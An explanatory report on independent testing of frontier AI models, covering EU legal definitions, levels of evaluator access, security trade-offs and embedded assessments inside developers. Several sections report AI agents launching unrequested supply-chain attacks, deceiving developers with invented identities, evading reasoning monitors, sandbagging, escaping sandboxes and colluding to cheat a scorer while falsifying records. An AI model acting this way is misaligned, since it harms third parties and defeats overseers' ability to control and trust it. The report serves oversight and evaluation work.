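# Independent evaluation of systemic risks from frontier AI models: access, benchmarks and red-teaming standards

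## What an independent evaluation of systemic risk is and who carries it out

An independent evaluation of a frontier AI model is a test of the model's dangers by people who do not work for the company that built it. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers already test them before release for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish some of the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for an outside check as well, because developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems and because launch deadlines put pressure on the safety teams that have to approve a release.

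### Systemic risk in EU law

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and companies that build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as these models improve.

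That definition is hard to apply to a model nobody has tested yet, so the Act adds a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on roughly 17 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it can change the threshold.

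Training compute is a crude proxy because it measures how much computation went into training and only roughly indicates what the resulting model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

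The rules they drafted are the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes such weapons significantly easier to obtain, or increases the damage they could do.
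- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

They must also search for other systemic risks that their own model might pose.

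### What a test can ask

Whether a model is dangerous depends on its capability, its propensity and its safeguards. For cyberattacks, capability is whether the model can break into a well-defended network, given tools and time. Propensity is what the model tends to do, such as whether it will break in unasked because that is a shortcut to finishing some other task. Safeguards include refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs, and the question is whether the product refuses when a criminal asks for help, and still refuses after the hundredth rewording.

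Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testing a model's hacking skill helps evaluators judge whether it could do this, but they need a propensity test to judge whether it will.

The questions also require different set-ups. An evaluator measuring capability wants a version of the model with few safeguards, because a refusal can be mistaken for an inability. Measuring safeguards requires attacking the version that customers will get. Propensity is hard to measure in either version, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

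### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

People in the field use the term "model evaluation" loosely. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. It may be a fixed set of questions, a practical task, a simulation, or a study of how much better people perform with the model's help. The funder Open Philanthropy applies the word to the whole measuring process, including the test conditions, the grading and how the evaluator reports the result.

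Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which people or programs attack a model to find failures, changing their approach according to how it responds. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but how much can be learned from a failed attack depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were.

An audit is broader than a model evaluation because it examines the company. The auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard. This includes checking whether the company ran the tests it described, whether the model it tested is the one it shipped, and how well it guards the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use of models too, since a system can cause harm even if the company never sells it. A model evaluation can be one piece of evidence in an audit but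 cannot replace it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, groups outside assessments by how they relate to the developer's own work. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check that work, for example by rerunning the developer's tests, examining whether the tests measure what they should, or reviewing the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods, including adversarial attacks. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

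The Forum's members are the companies under test, so its views on when outsiders are useful should be treated with some caution. The distinction is still sound, and readers should look for it in any claim that "third parties tested the model". A team that reruns the developer's test may well catch a scoring error, but it will miss whatever the test was not designed to find. A reviewer may notice that a test is missing but will not learn what it would have found.

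### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The evaluator begins with a risk scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what they already know and which steps they must complete. Risks left out of the scenario can go untested. If the team imagines only a novice, for example, it won't test whether the model could help a trained biologist with one difficult step.

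The scenario leads to a claim that evidence could disprove. One of the Forum's examples is "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Someone has to set a numerical threshold for "meaningfully", preferably before anyone has seen a result. The usual mistake at this stage is to measure something related to the claim instead of the claim itself. For example, a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but reveal little about the ability to build a weapon.

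The evaluator and the developer then agree on which version of the model the evaluator can use, for how long, with how much computing power and under what confidentiality terms. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they note that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluation's scope can narrow considerably at this stage. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its assessment and ultimately got four days. The Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods.

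The next step is testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) outlines a suitable design, in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model. The uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Suppose 3 of 30 novices succeed unaided and 9 of another 30 succeed with the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 40 points, and those two ends would call for very different decisions. Software bugs and refusals also make a model look less able than it is, and the Code asks developers to pay for the engineering work that catches them.

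Interpretation means working out what a test result implies about risk outside the test. An evaluator who finds no uplift has learned that these novices, with this version of the model and this much time, gained nothing that the study could detect. Concluding that the model is harmless would treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Forum lists as a common reasoning flaw. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test.

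The evaluator writes up the findings, and the developer often mentions them in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. NPR notes that system cards can give little detail about how the evaluator reached a result, and a score is nearly useless to readers who don't know the test conditions.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Under the Code, it goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable against tiers it defined in advance; otherwise it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that developers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable. If the threshold is so high that no plausible result could reach it, or if the company will launch on the planned date regardless of the result, even a flawless evaluation will not affect the release decision.

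### The evaluators

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception, especially in models that pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems, and its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio, the nonprofit from the Astra case, specialises in biology.

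Governments run their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the US Department of Commerce. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, unlike the other two bodies, is a regulator.

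### From pledges to legal duties

Outside testing of frontier models grew out of voluntary commitments. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) reports that 15 leading companies had signed White House commitments calling for external red-teaming, and that the UK had set up a £100 million taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies undertook to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to consider the findings of outside evaluators where appropriate. The EU then made risk assessment a legal duty under its AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties apply to new models from 2 August 2025, and enforcement, including requests for information and model access, begins a year later. The Act does not outright require companies to hire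 outside evaluators. In the United States, companies still make voluntary commitments. In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

As the promises and duties have multiplied, so has the worry that an evaluation without adequate access, common benchmarks or set protocols may show only that somebody followed a procedure. Anderljung and colleagues warned early on that badly designed scrutiny could create "a false sense of security", and that evaluators who fear legal liability may retreat into "check-list, compliance-focused approaches". They cited the energy company Enron, whose outside auditors missed a fraud partly because they lacked independence from its management and worked to formulaic standards. Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing than exists today, but they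 also warn that it could become a "checkbox exercise". Open Philanthropy focuses on measurement and worries that the current approach to evaluations "isn't mature enough" for the role that governments expect it to play.

Brundage and colleagues report that testing by UK AISI and CAISI before release has found safety problems that developers then fixed, so at least some evaluations are more than a formality. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models, though he also called transparency "quite poor". Each evaluation therefore has to be judged by how likely it was to produce a bad result if the model was dangerous. If that likelihood is close to zero, a clean report is almost no evidence that the model is safe, even if everyone followed the steps faithfully.

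## Levels of access to the model and what each lets an evaluator find

An evaluator who can only chat with the finished product may have little chance of discovering that the underlying model is dangerous, even if the danger is severe. Researchers have argued since at least 2024 about how much more access evaluators need. That year, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means an evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, without seeing what happens in between.

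Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, summarise the argument that evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs and that their choice reflects their own assumptions. Evaluators may also misjudge why the model behaved as it did, because they know little about its design. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Casper co-wrote, add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off.

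### From the public interface to the weights

Each higher level of access lets an evaluator answer a new question and removes one source of false negatives, which are dangers the test misses.

The lowest level of access is the public product. Testing it shows whether the product does something dangerous when a user asks it to or an attacker manipulates it. Skilled evaluators can find a lot this way. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's evaluator, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and then attacked the released version. CAISI found two security holes and at first thought them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using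 and impersonated the user on other websites.

Public access is a poor way to show that a model lacks an ability, because an evaluator can mistake a refusal for an inability. An evaluator limited to the public version also starts work after the developer has decided to release the model.

Public interfaces cap the number of requests, so they are also bad for measuring rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs on average, an evaluator has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of seeing it at least once in 300 runs, and about a 95% chance in 3,000 runs. Higher rate limits let an evaluator measure how often something happens. They help much less with finding a backdoor, because the hidden behaviour won't appear unless someone types the phrase that triggers it.

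Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable to do a task or did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave several outside groups direct access to this text, and that this access let them identify sandbagging or scheming that might not have been visible otherwise.

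The reasoning text is useful only if the model writes down what matters. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, and the company thought the risk might largely be limited to tasks needing little reasoning. Even so, an evaluator can't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the model did nothing wrong.

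At the next level of access, the developer gives the evaluator a version of the model without safeguards. The developer can switch off the classifiers that filter inputs and outputs, or supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. The evaluator can then test what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. Repeating the test with the safeguards on shows how much protection they add.

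UK AISI tested the hacking ability of models without their safeguards on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had hardened against attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a run at $168 and reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A public version that refused to attack the network would have looked no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

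The Zero Energy result concerns the model and does not show how well the released product would resist misuse. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had tighter safeguards. UK AISI described the results as minimum capabilities. Removing safeguards gets rid of refusals, but a model may still have abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out.

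Grey-box access gives an evaluator some of the model's internals, which can include log-probabilities. These show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a particular dangerous answer is five tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who samples answers would need 100,000 tries on average to see it once, whereas one with log-probabilities could calculate that probability directly. But the calculation covers only the wordings the evaluator thinks of, and most dangerous answers can be worded in many ways.

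Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further on their own examples to find out what an adversary could get the model to do by retraining it. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or when the developer publishes the weights. Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on capability, because it can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

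Fine-tuning can also be expensive. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model adversarially to estimate the worst that others could do with it. OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations other than the large developers have the necessary infrastructure. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the final procedure. Whoever does the fine-tuning, it can miss behaviours that neither the training examples nor the test prompts cover.

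White-box access gives an evaluator the model's full internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input) and gradients (which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output). With gradients, an evaluator can calculate which change to a prompt moves the model towards a forbidden answer, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. Evaluators can also alter the activations directly, or train a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect from the activations whether, for example, the model is lying. White-box access offers the best chance of catching something that appears in neither the model's written reasoning nor its behaviour.

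However, the evidence for white-box methods comes from open models, and according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted these methods on a closed model as of January 2026. The advantage could plausibly carry over to the most capable closed models, but nobody has demonstrated it. A probe also detects only what its maker trained it to detect, so even full access can't prove that a model is safe.

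### The three Access Levels

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | Queries before release, versions from different points in training, a helpful-only version, reasoning text, and filters on or off | System prompt, available tools, dual-use topics in the training data, the design and performance of safeguards, and the developer's statements about its own results | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
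| AL2: grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, and the filters' responses | Deployment settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's evaluation methods | Releases with significant jumps in capability |
| AL3: white-box | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator chooses, and direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and rules on staff access | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the evaluation, or cases where privacy tools can support it |

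Evaluators get at least 20 business days of testing at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. In the table, the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and dual-use topics are those with both peaceful and harmful uses.

The Code offers three standards for what counts as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

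AL1 is more demanding than the term "black-box" suggests. The paper bases part of it on a rule in the Code that gives outside evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning text, for monitoring after release. The paper argues that sharing the same things before release would probably cost the developer no more and create no greater security risk. It also considers AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today.

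Readers still can't reliably infer what access an evaluator had from the label alone. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but place raw reasoning text in AL2, so a developer that withheld it could claim AL1 under their definition but not under the other paper's.

A developer can partly make up for a weakness in one kind of access by strengthening another. When time is short, for instance, log-probabilities let an evaluator get precise results from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues stress that this has limits, because some backdoors would be very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator had the full training data.

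Choosing the access level by how much more capable the new model is is also circular, because the purpose of the evaluation may be to find that out. If a developer wrongly thinks a release is a minor update, it will give evaluators AL1, the level least likely to expose the mistake. A safer rule would start from a higher level and require evidence before lowering it.

### What developers have given evaluators

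In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the access eight developers had given outside testers, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. Four of the entries describe how deep the access went.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |
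| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box access with filters off | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | No figure |

Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research pre-release snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two groups had a week or less with the model, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

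None of these entries mentions fine-tuning, activations or weights. On the scale proposed two months later, all the model access belongs to AL1, and so do the rate limits. These limits varied. Google DeepMind and xAI gave evaluators higher quotas than customers get but kept explicit caps, while Z.ai reported no limits.

Some evaluators have seen more of the safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores, design details and known vulnerabilities. This access is closer to AL2, but it helps more with testing a product's defences than with measuring what the model can do.

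The survey answers are also hard to verify. xAI reported more than five weeks of access but did not name the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues, working from public documents, wrote that no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days (four weeks) of access.

Even evaluators with generous access may be testing a model that differs from the one released. OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of GPT-5 as well as the launch candidates, and xAI reported that it released the same version of Grok-4 that went through the last round of safety tests. Results from an early version are weaker evidence about the released model, because the developer may have made changes after the test.

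OpenAI by default gives outside assessors production-ready models, and offers deeper access when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. The company being tested therefore judges what access the tester needs. Access to the same model can also vary a lot between evaluators. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio got the four days of access described earlier, while UK AISI got a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers switched off.

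### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

To find out whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out attacks that nobody had asked for, UK AISI gave it a security test in a simulation, where no attack could reach a live system. UK AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the main results.

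GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, on software outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. During its runs, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After UK AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

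The newer model often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission.

A test of the public version could have missed most of this, because the classifiers are designed to block such activity. Suppose, for illustration, that they stopped 95% of the attacks. Completed attacks would fall to about 1.5% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times would have roughly an even chance of seeing no completed attack, and would be unlikely to notice the difference between the models. They might see that a filter had intervened, but not how far the model would have gone without it. Without the reasoning text, they also couldn't tell whether a model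 had misunderstood the automated reply or had recognized what it was and continued anyway.

The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often customers will see such attacks, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them. UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were fake and behaved differently as a result. Probes on the model's activations might have helped check this, but such methods are still experimental.

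Finding no failures would also have needed careful interpretation. OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. The section, which covers whether the model behaves as intended, now cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to be wary of giving outsiders deep access. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards by training it further. Less complete access can leak secrets too. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and a record of successful jailbreaks would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several companies could inadvertently pass on know-how from one to another.

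After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved external researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection.

With input from 39 experts, RUSI built a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. Reading a model's internals gets a high rating for model theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals is the riskiest type overall, with high ratings for tampering with the model and bypassing its safeguards, among other risks.

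Ordinary querying is among the least risky types of access, yet it still gets a medium rating for model theft because a competitor can train a copy on the answers. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's public interface. Denying evaluators that interface would do little to prevent copying, because paying customers can use it too. The matrix therefore supports fitting controls to each type of access more than refusing access altogether.

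Much of the risk comes from letting the weights leave the developer's systems, which even white-box testing doesn't strictly require. Evaluators can send requests through an interface that returns activations or gradients while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can also work on site. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document review rooms, escorts and staff screening to let outsiders inspect sensitive material. Hurel and colleagues add computing environments that block exports, hardware security keys, and credentials that expire automatically so that access doesn't stay open after the evaluation ends.

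Privacy-preserving tools could further protect confidential information during evaluations. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where an evaluator's test and a developer's model can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the data behind it. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither is ready for routine use on frontier models. Both need to handle large computations more efficiently, and secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

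The RUSI framework describes its ratings as indicative, acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical, and leaves out access by government regulators. Google funded the work, although the most useful finding, that risk depends on the type of access, makes it harder for developers to justify refusing access.

Some of the proposed controls also conflict with independent testing. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and having the developer review patterns in their queries. But a developer that sees the test questions could train the next model to do well on them. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A neutral party could perhaps hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach, but it would need funding and the trust of both sides.

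The matrix also focuses on harm that people cause, by malice or by mistake, but an unprotected model can also do harm by itself. In 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it. AI agents then took what AISI described as sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, which better vetting of the evaluators would not have prevented.

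Cutting off the internet would make such tests safer but less realistic, and would give the model another clue that it is in a simulation. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. OpenAI had by then restricted its internal work with GPT-6 Astra, and it committed to giving outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

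## Embedded assessments inside the developer

Even an evaluator with a model's weights would not know how the developer was using the model. Developers now use their most capable models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing code, running experiments and helping to train other models. These agents may work with fewer guardrails than the public product, and some can access model weights, training systems or the code the company runs on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that outsiders often need to be inside the company to assess the resulting risks. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work.

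### What a test through an interface leaves out

An outside tester who queries a model through an interface sees how the model and any attached filters respond, but not how the developer supervises its own agents. If two companies ran the same model and only one monitored its agents' actions, the tester would see no difference.

Developers supervise agents with monitors, often AI models themselves, which read records of the agents' actions and flag suspicious ones. A monitor prevents harm only if it covers the activity, recognises the harm and raises a flag that somebody reviews in time. Suppose a company's monitors cover 95% of agent activity and recognise 80% of the harmful actions in that activity, and reviewers review half of the flags in time. If the three rates are independent, the company stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%, of harmful actions. An outside tester can't measure any of these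 rates, and a company that published only the 80% recognition rate would look much safer than it was.

Averages can also mislead when the small share of traffic that goes unmonitored includes the dangerous activity. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which agents broke into Hugging Face.

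The same problem applies to the restrictions on agents, such as which websites, passwords and computing power they can use. A developer could build a copy of its internal set-up for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the real set-up keeps changing.

Evaluators also may not be able to tell from a finished model how it was trained. Anthropic has disclosed that a technical error made rewards in 8% of the episodes in a training process depend partly on the model's private reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning could teach a model to write thoughts that look good to the grader. An evaluator who relies on reasoning text to catch sandbagging would want to check the training records for this kind of error.

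### One researcher at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions.

Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. METR (2026) concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Another was a bug that left part of the agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

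These results support embedding evaluators inside the developer, but they provide less evidence about whether the monitoring works as a whole. METR's account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised a flag, so the last rate in the calculation above remained unknown. It also does not describe what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused to fix something.

METR included the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The rest of the report shows how much an outsider can learn without going on site. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI. An evaluator can use a questionnaire to learn what a company knows and has not published, but not to find a bug that the company hasn't noticed.

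### Six days at OpenAI

The second case was an investigation of an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym escaped the sandboxes meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents had been doing. They published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

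Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days working together to trick the scorer into accepting it. According to the investigators, one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the scorer worked. This matters for prevention because a company that blamed the break-in only on a weak sandbox might leave that motive in place.

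The investigators worked under severe limits. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, and agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. OpenAI had planned for two days on site and agreed to further visits after early drafts of the report exposed gaps. OpenAI also decided which dates counted as part of the incident.

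The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. The broad account of the message board and the cheating is probably still correct despite such errors, since it is based on many records, but claims about what particular agents intended are less reliable.

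OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators state that, unless the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is much more credible coming from them than it would be from OpenAI.

METR has since outlined a fuller investigation, which it expects to take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, this would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The earlier assessment could hardly have settled either question in six days spent mostly on transcripts.

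METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. They examined the company's internal monitoring, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, in which the evaluators could not disclose where OpenAI had made redactions, so outsiders had little basis for judging the safeguards.

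### Seven design questions

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment begins. The paper is frank about the limits of both early cases, but it is not a detached view of METR's work, because Rein was among those who commented on the draft.

The paper recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and the alignment of the models. For alignment, evaluators would test versions of the model saved during training and assess whether today's methods will still work on the models expected in three, six and twelve months. A developer's own alignment tests can miss serious problems. For example, Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model known as "Hacker-Opus", even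 though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

The paper recommends that evaluators gather information from live systems, staff and documents. Documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. Staff can describe unrecorded habits and worries, though they may censor themselves. Tests on live systems can show whether the documents and staff accounts are accurate. Evaluators should have the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees doing comparable risk assessments. If they ask for more, the developer should agree unless it can give them a specific reason for refusing.

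The paper argues for embedding evaluators continuously. A fixed period is easier to plan, but the two sides have to choose its length before the evaluators understand the systems, as the extra visits to OpenAI showed. A flexible period solves that problem, but the developer may still change its models, monitors and permissions before the next assessment. Regulators in other industries already station inspectors permanently on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at each nuclear power plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

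When assessors can't be permanently present, the timing of their visits matters. Developers who choose the timing tend to schedule assessments when they expect good results, and a regular schedule gives them time to make things look better beforehand. Reviews triggered by incidents depend on the developer reporting them. Unannounced visits, which international nuclear inspectors use, avoid these problems but are burdensome to host at short notice. The paper recommends, as a stopgap, regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

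A contract should set out the terms of the assessment, including access, security and a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to take legal action against evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The paper takes its minimum conditions for independence from the AI Evaluator Forum: evaluators should have final say over their own reports, declare and manage conflicts of interest, do no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on what they find.

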